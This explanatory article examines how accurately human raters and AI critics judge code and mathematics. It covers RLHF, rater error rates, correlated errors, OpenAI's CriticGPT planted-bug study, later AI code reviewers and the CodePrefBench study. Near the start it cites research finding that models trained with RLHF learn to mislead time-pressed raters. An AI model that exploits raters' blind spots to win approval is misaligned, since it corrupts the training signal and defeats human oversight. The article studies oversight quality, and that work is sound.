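# How accurately human raters judge code and mathematics when the right answer is known

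## What rater accuracy means and how it is measured

Companies that develop AI language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. Raters may be contractors, students, working programmers or mathematicians. Some compare two programs for the same task and pick the better one, while others judge whether a single program or derivation is right or wrong. The companies use these judgements to train the model further, so a rater's error can affect what the model writes later.

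Whether code or mathematics is correct does not depend on the rater's opinion. A sorting program that leaves the list out of order is wrong even if a rater approves it. To measure accuracy, researchers can give raters outputs whose correctness they have already established by other means and count how often the raters misjudge them. Much of what raters judge cannot be checked this way. For example, nobody can prove that one condolence letter is better than another.

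### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the outline that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, developers begin with a language model that already follows instructions. They then do three things:

1. They collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater records which is better.
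2. They fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, which learns to give any answer a single score for how much people would like it.
3. They train the language model against that score. It writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

A rater's mistake enters the dataset when developers collect comparisons, and no later step is designed to remove it. Suppose a rater compares two functions that compute an average and prefers the one with tidier comments, without noticing that it crashes on an empty list. The dataset records only that the rater preferred this function. The reward model learns from that record and thousands of others, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores without anyone running the code.

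Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the same chain as three different rewards. The first is the reward developers want to give, for a correct program. The second is the approval of human raters, who are short of time and overlook subtle errors. The third is the reward model's score, which imitates the raters' approval and inherits its weaknesses. Training directly optimizes only this score.

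Lambert points out that the winning answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the other one. If both programs fail, a rater who prefers the less broken one has made no mistake. Where an automatic check exists, developers can replace the rater by rewarding a model directly for passing the check, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or by automatically pairing a correct mathematical answer with an incorrect one. So the measured error rates are perhaps most useful as a guide to tasks that have no such check, where raters' mistakes go uncounted.

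### Four ways of knowing the right answer

To score a rater, researchers need verified truth, meaning correctness established independently of the rater's opinion. They get it from four sources, each of which establishes a slightly different kind of correctness.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Wen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all of them. Passing shows only that the program behaves correctly on the inputs in the suite. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had written to the same specification. Every program had passed 200 random tests. Over the next million tests, 21 of the programs failed at least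 once, though all 27 succeeded more than 99% of the time.

A planted bug is a mistake that somebody puts into a program on purpose. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is an OpenAI study of CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on faults in code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They therefore knew that a program contained that particular bug. The program may well contain other bugs that ChatGPT introduced, so the planted one doesn't show whether a reviewer's other complaints are justified.

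An answer key lists the correct final answers to a set of problems. It can be used to check a result but not the reasoning behind it, since a derivation can reach the right number through two errors that cancel. A machine-checked proof covers the reasoning as well. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step against the rules of logic. This shows that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person must still judge whether the statement expresses the problem that a mathematician had in mind.

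### Counting the mistakes

A rater who judges one program at a time can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is judging a wrong program correct, and false rejection is judging a correct program wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, also uses these terms. Wen and colleagues call false acceptance a "false positive", which can confuse readers from software testing, where a false positive is usually an alarm about a bug that isn't there.

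Suppose a rater judges 100 programs, of which 40 are wrong. The verdicts here are invented.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong programs | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The rater approves 57 correct programs and rejects 22 wrong ones, so 79 of the 100 judgments are right and overall accuracy is 79%. The rater rejects 3 of the 60 correct programs, a false rejection rate of 5%, and approves 18 of the 40 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of 45%. Of the 75 programs that the rater approves, 18 are wrong, or 24%.

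Overall accuracy also depends on the share of wrong programs in the sample, even when the rater's error rates stay the same. For a rater who rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 45% of wrong ones, accuracy is 91% if 10 in 100 programs are wrong, one point better than accepting everything. If 80 in 100 are wrong, accuracy falls to 63%, and about 65% of the programs the rater approves are wrong. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of wrong outputs in the sample, and two studies with different shares can't be compared on accuracy alone.

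The imbalance in the table also appears in a study of real raters. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks a function's result and raises an error if the check fails. The programmers rightly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so their false rejection rate was 26% and their false acceptance rate was 51%. The study balanced correct and incorrect assertions, so overall accuracy was about 61%. With nine correct assertions for every incorrect one, the same error rates would make overall accuracy about ten points higher. The programmers' confidence was around four out of five for both kinds of assertion, so it did not reflect their lower accuracy on the incorrect ones.

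Such a flaw can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion goes through the pairs but skips any with equal values, when it should only skip comparing an entry with itself. Given the list 2, 2, 9 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion raises an error.

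For reviewers who write comments, researchers use the catch rate, the share of known bugs that the reviewer reports. A reviewer can get a high catch rate by complaining about every line, so the rate should be given together with the number of spurious reports, which are claims of bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include spurious reports.

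Comparisons have their own measure. Pairwise accuracy is how often a rater picks the correct output from a pair in which exactly one is correct, and guessing gives 50%. It can be linked to the other error rates with a simple model. Imagine that the rater in the table judges each program of a pair separately, picks the one that passes, and flips a coin if both pass or both fail. Pairwise accuracy is then 1 minus the average of the two error rates:

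1 − (0.05 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.75

An advantage of this measure is that it does not depend on the share of wrong programs. However, a score of 75% does not show which kind of error the rater makes. A rater with 25% false acceptance and 25% false rejection would also score 75%. Real raters may also do better than the model predicts, because seeing two programs side by side can draw attention to the line where the programs differ.

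### Why agreement is not accuracy

Verified answers are often unavailable, so many projects instead report the agreement rate, which is how often two raters give the same verdict. But raters can agree and both be wrong. For example, two raters checking the earlier assertion about close numbers might each try a few lists, such as 1, 5, 9 and 1, 1.2, 9, without thinking to try one with a repeated number. Both would then wrongly accept the assertion. A third rater with the same habits would only make their verdict look more reliable.

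In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use measurement theory to distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct. They argue that agreement between raters is evidence of reliability but doesn't establish validity, because raters can share flawed assumptions or misread an instruction in the same way.

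Higher agreement can even go with lower accuracy. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently agree on 82% of programs, while two who are each right 80% of the time and are wrong about the same programs agree on all of them. But when two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement.

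OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is a case where this matters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an agreement rate of 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data, and 77.3% among a separate group. If every comparison had one right answer, the first group's average accuracy could be at most about 86%. It could also be far lower. (Many of the comparisons were surely matters of taste with no right answer at all, which makes the figure harder still to interpret.)

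Adding raters doesn't settle the question either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raters raised this to 77%. Two explanations could account for this result. If the researchers were always right, unrelated rater mistakes would have put the majority at about 81%, so the lower figure suggests that the raters were making the same mistakes. If the researchers erred as often as the raters did, unrelated mistakes would predict about 78%, close to the actual figure. Summaries have no test suite that could show which explanation is right.

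### Independent and shared errors

Errors are independent when one rater's mistake on a program does not change the chance that another rater also gets it wrong. If two raters each accept 45% of wrong programs and their errors are independent, they will both accept about 20% of them (0.45 × 0.45). If they always miss the same bugs, they will both accept 45%. A shared error is one that most raters make on the same item, and adding raters does not remove it.

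Knight and Leveson ran their experiment to find out whether people who work separately make independent errors. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program at once and trusting the majority output, which works best if the versions rarely fail together. The 27 students, at two universities, were told not to discuss the task with each other. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 125 of the million tests if their failures were independent, but this happened on 1,255. Some of these joint failures came from gaps in reasoning. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of the two cases.

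That experiment tested people writing code, but data from Wen and colleagues hint that judging code is similar. Their raters' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the test results (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match). If the raters agreed only because their verdicts tracked the correct answer, the correlation between them should be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. This calculation is rough because it treats all the raters as alike, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that the raters checked programs in much the same way, by writing two or three simple tests, and so missed the same bugs.

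Majority voting still helps when voters share errors, but it helps less. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. It found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

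Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide as much information as fewer than five independent judges. The correlation among human raters may be quite different.

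The formula describes how steady the panel's vote is, not whether the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of items on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose again that there are 100 programs. On 90 of them, each rater has an 80% chance of a correct verdict, and the other 10 contain a bug that 70% of raters miss. A single rater will be right on 75 programs on average. A very large panel will be right on the 90 and wrong on the other 10, by a clear majority every time.

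## Contractors looking for planted bugs, with and without CriticGPT

If researchers plant a bug in a program, they can check whether a rater notices it, and they don't have to write a test suite for that program. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They mainly wanted to know whether a critic model such as CriticGPT could help these contractors review code, so they also had to measure how well the contractors did without help.

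### How the contractors planted the bugs

Nearly all the programs came from answers in OpenAI's RLHF data that ChatGPT had written for ordinary requests. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the code and wrote a description of it.

One of the paper's examples, a mistake ChatGPT made on its own, shows how small a serious bug can be. The function is supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code works out the file's full path and checks that it starts with "/safedir". But /safedir_old/passwords.txt also starts with those characters, so the function would open a file from a different folder. The code looks careful, and it would pass most of the tests a reviewer is likely to try.

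The researchers asked contractors to test each planted bug on a critic and confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This is a fairly weak filter. A bug that the critic catches half the time would pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and one it catches nine times out of ten would pass 27% of the time. The researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule, though they twice gave the contractors a newer critic to test against. They found that the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves. Any bias it introduced into the later comparison between people and models was probably against the models, since it removed bugs that a model always caught.

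The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

### How they scored the reviews

Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They came from the same pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up in reference manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could decline an item and did so 4% of the time, usually because it was broken or not in English.

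Contractors scored four reviews of the same program side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. No contractor scored their own review. They were shown a description of the planted bug and rated whether each review pointed it out, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). They also assessed whether the review missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall.

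The catch rate still depends on human judgment, but that judgment is much easier than reviewing the code. Someone who has already read that the path check accepts /safedir_old only has to decide whether a comment describes the same fault. Contractors agreed with each other more often on this than on whether a review was complete or contained nitpicks. A reviewer who reports a different real bug but misses the planted one gets no credit in the catch rate.

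### What the contractors missed

The contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and far fewer than ordinary ChatGPT did when prompted to write a critique. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart without printing the percentages, and OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), doesn't give them either.

The numbers that the researchers do print point the same way. When contractors compared reviews of a program with a planted bug, they preferred a model's review to a human one more than 80% of the time. The paper expresses such preferences as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which the chance that A beats B is

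1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. The researchers also picked out the 10% of cases in which their largest tampering classifier was most confidently wrong, and critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs there.

McAleese and colleagues read through the human reviews to see what had gone wrong, and give three reasons in order of importance:

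1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments, than the models did.
2. They sometimes lacked the knowledge that a task required, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the planted bugs were simply hard to spot.

If short reviews were the main cause, the catch rate partly measures how long the contractors kept looking after they had found something to write about. Better pay or a checklist might raise the rate. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, and describe their reviewers only as representative of the contractors OpenAI was using. That is the right group to test in a study of RLHF, because their ratings end up in the training data. They also had plenty of time. A contractor who only has to choose between two answers may well spend less than 50 minutes on them and catch fewer bugs.

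CriticGPT was trained on thousands of planted bugs of the same kind, but that can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because ordinary ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors.

The experiment can't provide a false rejection rate, because every program in the set contained a bug and a reviewer who rejected them all would have been right every time. The closest measure is the number of spurious bug reports.

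### Training the critic, and the price of catching more

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, in much the same way as ChatGPT itself, except that the contractors rated critiques of programs. For most of the training data, the contractor who rated the critiques had just planted the bug. That person ranked three critiques by models together with a fourth that consisted of their own description of the bug. (They tended to be generous to their own.)

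The planted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often about critiques of such code, so the reward model learned less from their ratings. This is a small example of rater error affecting a trained model, although GPT-4, rather than people, rated these critics.

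Training the critic greatly reduced the number of planted bugs it missed. The researchers roughly extrapolate that a model trained like ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few.

Since longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more spurious reports, the researchers added a search procedure to control the balance. The critic has to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code. It writes four possible continuations, the reward model selects the best two, and the critic extends each of those in four ways. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate critiques. The procedure then picks the one with the highest value of

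reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. By changing the modifier, the researchers could make CriticGPT write more or fewer comments without retraining it. The version they used for most results made about four comments per program.

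The researchers could not work out which setting was best for RLHF, because collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting and training a model on each was too expensive. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and spurious reports than ordinary ChatGPT but many more than the human reviewers, and the researchers call its rate "still quite high".

Even that rate is hard to interpret, because contractors decided which reported bugs were spurious, with no test to confirm their judgments. A contractor who doesn't understand a correct complaint may well call it fake. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk by one of the CriticGPT researchers, describes the same problem with a later AI reviewer. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate its comments, and they still found it hard to say whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Several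 times, Trębacz dismissed a comment on her own code and found only after an hour's investigation that the model was right. If the contractors in 2024 made the same mistake, some of CriticGPT's supposedly invented bugs were real. They could also have accepted false complaints as real, since a confident but false complaint can be just as hard to check.

### Contractors working with the critic

To test assistance, the researchers pre-filled the contractor's review with CriticGPT's comments. The contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, but added new ones less often.

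This part of the study used naturally occurring bugs that an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's answers. Other contractors preferred reviews written with CriticGPT to those written without it 60.4% of the time. The paper gives an interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, but at an unusually low confidence level of 69%. A conventional 95% interval would run from roughly 56% to 65%, so the preference is real but moderate.

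Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer spurious reports because the contractors deleted some of its false claims. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's unaided reviews to human ones 62.8% of the time, and adding a person did not make the reviews more popular.

OpenAI announced that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted review. It doesn't measure what share of the bugs assisted people caught, or how much more often they would pick the better program. In explaining why they planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues warn that preferences depend partly on style and may overstate how good a model is. Contractors also disagreed a good deal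 about which critique was better overall, particularly when they had no description of a known bug.

A better-liked review may not lead to a better rating. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes rated incorrectly after seeing a bug that the critic had invented. In the same paper's test on pairs of competition programs, where a test suite determined which program was correct, critics did not significantly help contractors. A model's comments may also narrow what reviewers look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that developers who started from a GPT-4 review mostly looked at the code it flagged, and identified no more high-severity issues than developers working alone.

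Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made a more direct measurement, but with summaries instead of code, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI's forerunner to the CriticGPT study. They asked contractors to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of a text. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had designed to be hard to detect. Half of the reviewers worked alone, and the others could see eight critiques written by a model and adopt any of them with a click. The person who had written the misleading summary then checked whether the reviewers had found the intended flaw and whether their other complaints were justified.

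| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With CriticGPT's help, contractors' catch rate rose by 18 percentage points, and their complaints were about as reliable as without it. The size of the gain is uncertain, because each catch rate has a standard error of about 5 points, making the difference roughly two and a half times its own standard error. Contractors with CriticGPT still missed the planted bug more than half the time.

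In the same experiment, critiques also lowered reviewers' ratings of model-written summaries. Without critiques, reviewers reported flaws in 54% of these summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they reported flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Given the results in the table, some of this difference must come from better detection. But these summaries had no intended flaw to check against, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in ratings was deserved.

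### A second look at answers rated "flawless"

CriticGPT also found problems in data that OpenAI had already used. McAleese and colleagues took many ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT critique each one. When a critique claimed a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

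The 24% and 6% figures describe different sets of answers, so the fourfold difference doesn't show how much CriticGPT helped people notice problems. The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate set of "flawless" answers that, as far as the paper describes, the critic had not filtered. Flagged answers probably contain more problems, whether or not the contractor sees the critique.

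The size of this effect depends on how many answers the critic flagged, which the paper doesn't report. If it flagged a quarter of them, the downgraded answers would make up 0.25 × 24% = 6% of the total, no more than second readers found without any critique. CriticGPT would then have saved reviewers a lot of work by showing them where to look, but might not have made them any better at recognizing problems. If it flagged every answer, the fourfold difference would be the effect of the critique. A cleaner experiment would show the critiques of flagged answers to only half of the reviewers.

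The critique could also have led a contractor to rate an answer lower than it deserved. Neither the 24% nor the 6% was checked against a known right answer, so both are rates of disagreement between two people, one of whom may have seen a model's opinion. Most of the answers were to general, non-code requests to ChatGPT, which CriticGPT had not been trained on. The result suggests that "flawless" in OpenAI's data often meant that one person had noticed nothing wrong, but it doesn't provide an error rate for programs.

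### Planted bugs and natural ones

The main result may apply less well to everyday rating if planted bugs differ from the ones that ChatGPT makes without help. McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural ones that contractors had found earlier, and found that the planted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people, who wrote complete reviews less often for programs with planted bugs.

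This doesn't show that contractors are better at catching natural bugs in general, because the natural set contained only bugs that a contractor had already noticed, given a low rating and described clearly. It left out the bugs that contractors routinely overlook. Suppose that ChatGPT's programs contain 100 bugs, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are obscure, and that contractors catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. The natural set would then contain 54 obvious bugs and 4 obscure ones. A second contractor with the same abilities would catch about 84% of the bugs in that set, but only 58% of all 100. The true catch rate on ordinary code most likely lies between the rates for the two sets, since the planted set probably understates it and the natural set overstates it.

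CriticGPT's lead over ordinary ChatGPT was also larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that the contractors had rarely planted.

A more recent benchmark deals with part of this problem, though only for AI reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had spotted half of the bugs before the projects accepted the changes, while the other half were missed and reported later. The researchers gave an AI reviewer each original change without telling it there was a bug, and counted the bug as caught if it appeared among the reviewer's five most serious comments.

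The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted, but 64.2% of those they had missed. This gap would make sense if people and models have trouble with some of the same bugs. If so, a critic will help people least with the bugs they are most likely to miss. Even so, catching almost two thirds of the missed bugs is a great deal of help. The best result across both groups of bugs rose quickly, from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. When the researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand, they found that 3 were not fair tests. The benchmark also doesn't count spurious reports, though it restrains them with a limit of five comments.

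The programs in the CriticGPT study were also short. The answers in its training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (word fragments that language models process), or perhaps 40 lines of Python. A reviewer never had to look at a second file, and a contractor could usually point to the line at fault. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that arise from several distant parts of a program. In the 2026 benchmark, the AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about code elsewhere in the project. On private code from one large company, where such bugs were far more common, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. Nobody gave human reviewers the same test, but a contractor who had never seen the project would probably find those bugs hard too.

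McAleese and colleagues also did not train a model on ratings from assisted contractors and check whether it wrote better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the contractors' ratings and, in turn, the model. This is plausible, but they note that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. Unassisted contractors might overlook different bugs, but if they all start from the same critic's comments, they may all overlook the bugs it missed.

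### AI reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

In June 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its rating process. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in the OpenAI blog post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice. Their new reviewer can read a whole project and run its code. It examines every pull request (a proposed change to the code) at OpenAI.

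The new reviewer also reflects a clearer decision about spurious reports. Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by its expected benefit:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20, then a comment is worth making when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. Since engineers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong, OpenAI accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite for automated checks used in training a model, because a missed bug does more harm there than a false alarm. Their recommendation answers part of the question that the CriticGPT researchers had left open, but it concerns checks that score a model directly. When a human rater reads the comments,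 a false alarm can still put a wrong rating in the data.

At OpenAI, engineers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that they take the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because an engineer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct warning. The figure also doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer missed.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a team of AI reviewers. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That rate is much lower than CriticGPT's, but the two don't measure the same thing. The OpenAI contractors had to answer a question about fake problems for every review, whereas an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

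Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, estimates that the company's automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so they are close to the sample of natural, missed mistakes that the CriticGPT study lacked. But the estimate may be too high, because Anthropic's reviewers have access to a memory of past incidents and Clinton doesn't say whether the company removed the relevant records before the test.

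None of these company reports compares engineers with and without an AI reviewer on code with known bugs. OpenAI's closest work to such a comparison is still its pair of studies from 2022 and 2024. Trębacz said in her talk that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer, and might take its approval to mean that code was safe. Contractors in the 2024 study improved on CriticGPT mainly by deleting its false claims, which people can do only if they still check those claims.

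## Choosing the correct program from a pair

Contractors in the planted-bug study reviewed one program at a time, but RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Two studies from 2024 measured how often people chose the correct program when shown it alongside a wrong one for the same task.

### Competition problems at OpenAI

McAleese and colleagues report one of these tests in an appendix to the CriticGPT paper. They used programming-competition problems, which come with test suites, and had ChatGPT attempt each problem until they had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool as before then had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct. Unlike the reviewers in the planted-bug study, they could not run the code.

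Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The researchers show this only in a graph and don't give the percentages. They conclude that, with enough attempts from the model, they could build sets of pairs on which people struggled to tell the passing solution from the failing one. The graph shows only a small effect from giving the contractors a critique of each solution, and it isn't statistically significant.

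McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation compared with the amount used to find the solutions. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in every 50 attempts, the researchers need about 50 attempts to get one correct solution, but the critic, a model of similar ability, gets only one attempt at each critique. A model that fails 49 times out of 50 presumably gets something wrong about the problem, and it may well make the same mistake when it reads a failing solution. The critic would have a better chance on easier problems, but contractors need less help with those.

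The researchers did not test this explanation by giving the critic more attempts, and other things may have contributed. The critic was an early version that lacked the search procedure CriticGPT later used, and it commented on both solutions. If it invents a fault in the correct program and finds the real fault in the wrong one, the contractor sees two complaints and is no closer to a decision. So a rate of false reports that is tolerable in code review could make critiques nearly useless for choosing between two programs. Critics in late 2026 are far stronger, and some can run code, so the result may not hold for them.

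The pairs also differ from those in a real training set because the researchers ensured that each pair had exactly one correct solution. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two of its attempts contain exactly one correct solution with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a problem the model solves half the time, but about 4% for one it solves once in 50 attempts, because both solutions fail in 96% of pairs. A rater in ordinary training would therefore rarely have a correct program to choose on the hardest problems.

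### Developers judging correctness, speed and security

The other study does print its percentages. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built a benchmark called CodePrefBench, which includes three kinds of pair with a known right answer:

- Correctness: 660 pairs from short Python tasks with extensive tests. The correct program is a reference solution that a person wrote, and the wrong one is a language model's solution that failed the tests.
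- Efficiency: 352 pairs of working programs, one of which needs clearly fewer processor instructions.
- Security: 207 pairs in which a static analyzer, a tool that scans code for known risky patterns, finds a vulnerability in only one of the programs.

Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three assigned to each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Nearly all the developers had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so each pair took 23.4 person-minutes, or about $6.10 of labor at California's minimum wage.

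Despite this effort, the developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Liu and colleagues report that between 15.1% (correctness) and 40.3% (security) of the tasks remained unsolved.

These scores are not simply the share of pairs on which the developers chose correctly, because each pair without a decision counts as half right. The published figures are precise enough to work out how many pairs fell into each group:

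| | Right choice | No decision | Wrong choice | Developers' score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 498 | 124 | 38 | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 245 | 37 | 70 | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Security | 47 | 153 | 7 | 59.7% | 99.5% |

When judging correctness, the developers chose the wrong program in only 38 of the 660 pairs. They did not settle on either program in another 124, which account for most of the missing 15.1%. When they did decide, they were right 93% of the time. A rater forced to choose would have to guess on the undecided pairs, so 84.9% is a reasonable estimate of forced-choice accuracy. It may be slightly low, since people who can't decide often have a hunch that is better than chance.

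Efficiency looks worse when broken down this way. The developers chose a program in nearly nine pairs in ten, and 22% of those choices were wrong. On security, they called 74% of the pairs equally secure. Their notes suggest that the gap arose partly because they could check correctness by trying out the code, while judging speed and security required specialist knowledge.

The developers were nevertheless confident about all three kinds of pair. The paper lists three levels of confidence, and no developer reported the lowest. Even on security, their confidence was high in 80.8% of cases and very high in the other 19.2%. The scale had no middle level, so a developer with moderate doubts may have picked "high" as the nearest option. These ratings would have been little help to a company trying to discard doubtful comparisons, such as the 38 wrong choices on correctness or the 153 security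 pairs on which the developers missed the difference.

In one of the security pairs, all three developers preferred the unsafe program. Both programs look up a running process by its number. The unsafe one passes the request through the system's command shell with Python's os.popen, so somebody could supply a "number" that contains a command to delete files, and the shell would execute it. The other uses subprocess.run, which starts the lookup program directly and treats the same input as harmless text.

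### Who wrote the correct programs

The developers scored 16 percentage points higher on correctness than the best model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.8%, and several small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. All these models date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the developers' lead on such short programs has probably disappeared.

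Even in 2024, the developers' lead may have been partly an artifact. In every correctness pair, a person wrote the correct program and a model wrote the wrong one. Developers who recognized a model's style would have had a clue to the answer without checking the code, which would inflate their score. Raters in RLHF don't get this clue, because models write both answers.

The confound could instead have lowered accuracy, because models tend to write tidy, conventional code, which may look more trustworthy than a terse reference solution. A developer swayed by this would have done worse than with two programs of the same style.

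For the AI judges, the second possibility seems more likely. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models favor their own text. The AI judges did badly on correctness, where a model had written the wrong program. Most of them scored above 90% on security, where GPT-4o had written the secure version by repairing the vulnerable one. They scored in between on efficiency, where models had written both programs. A preference for model-written code would produce this pattern, but so would security being the easiest category and correctness the hardest, and the benchmark results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

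McAleese and colleagues avoided the confound by pairing a passing and a failing solution from the same model. However, their pairs came from problems chosen to be difficult, and they didn't print percentages, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 84.9% would remain without the confound.

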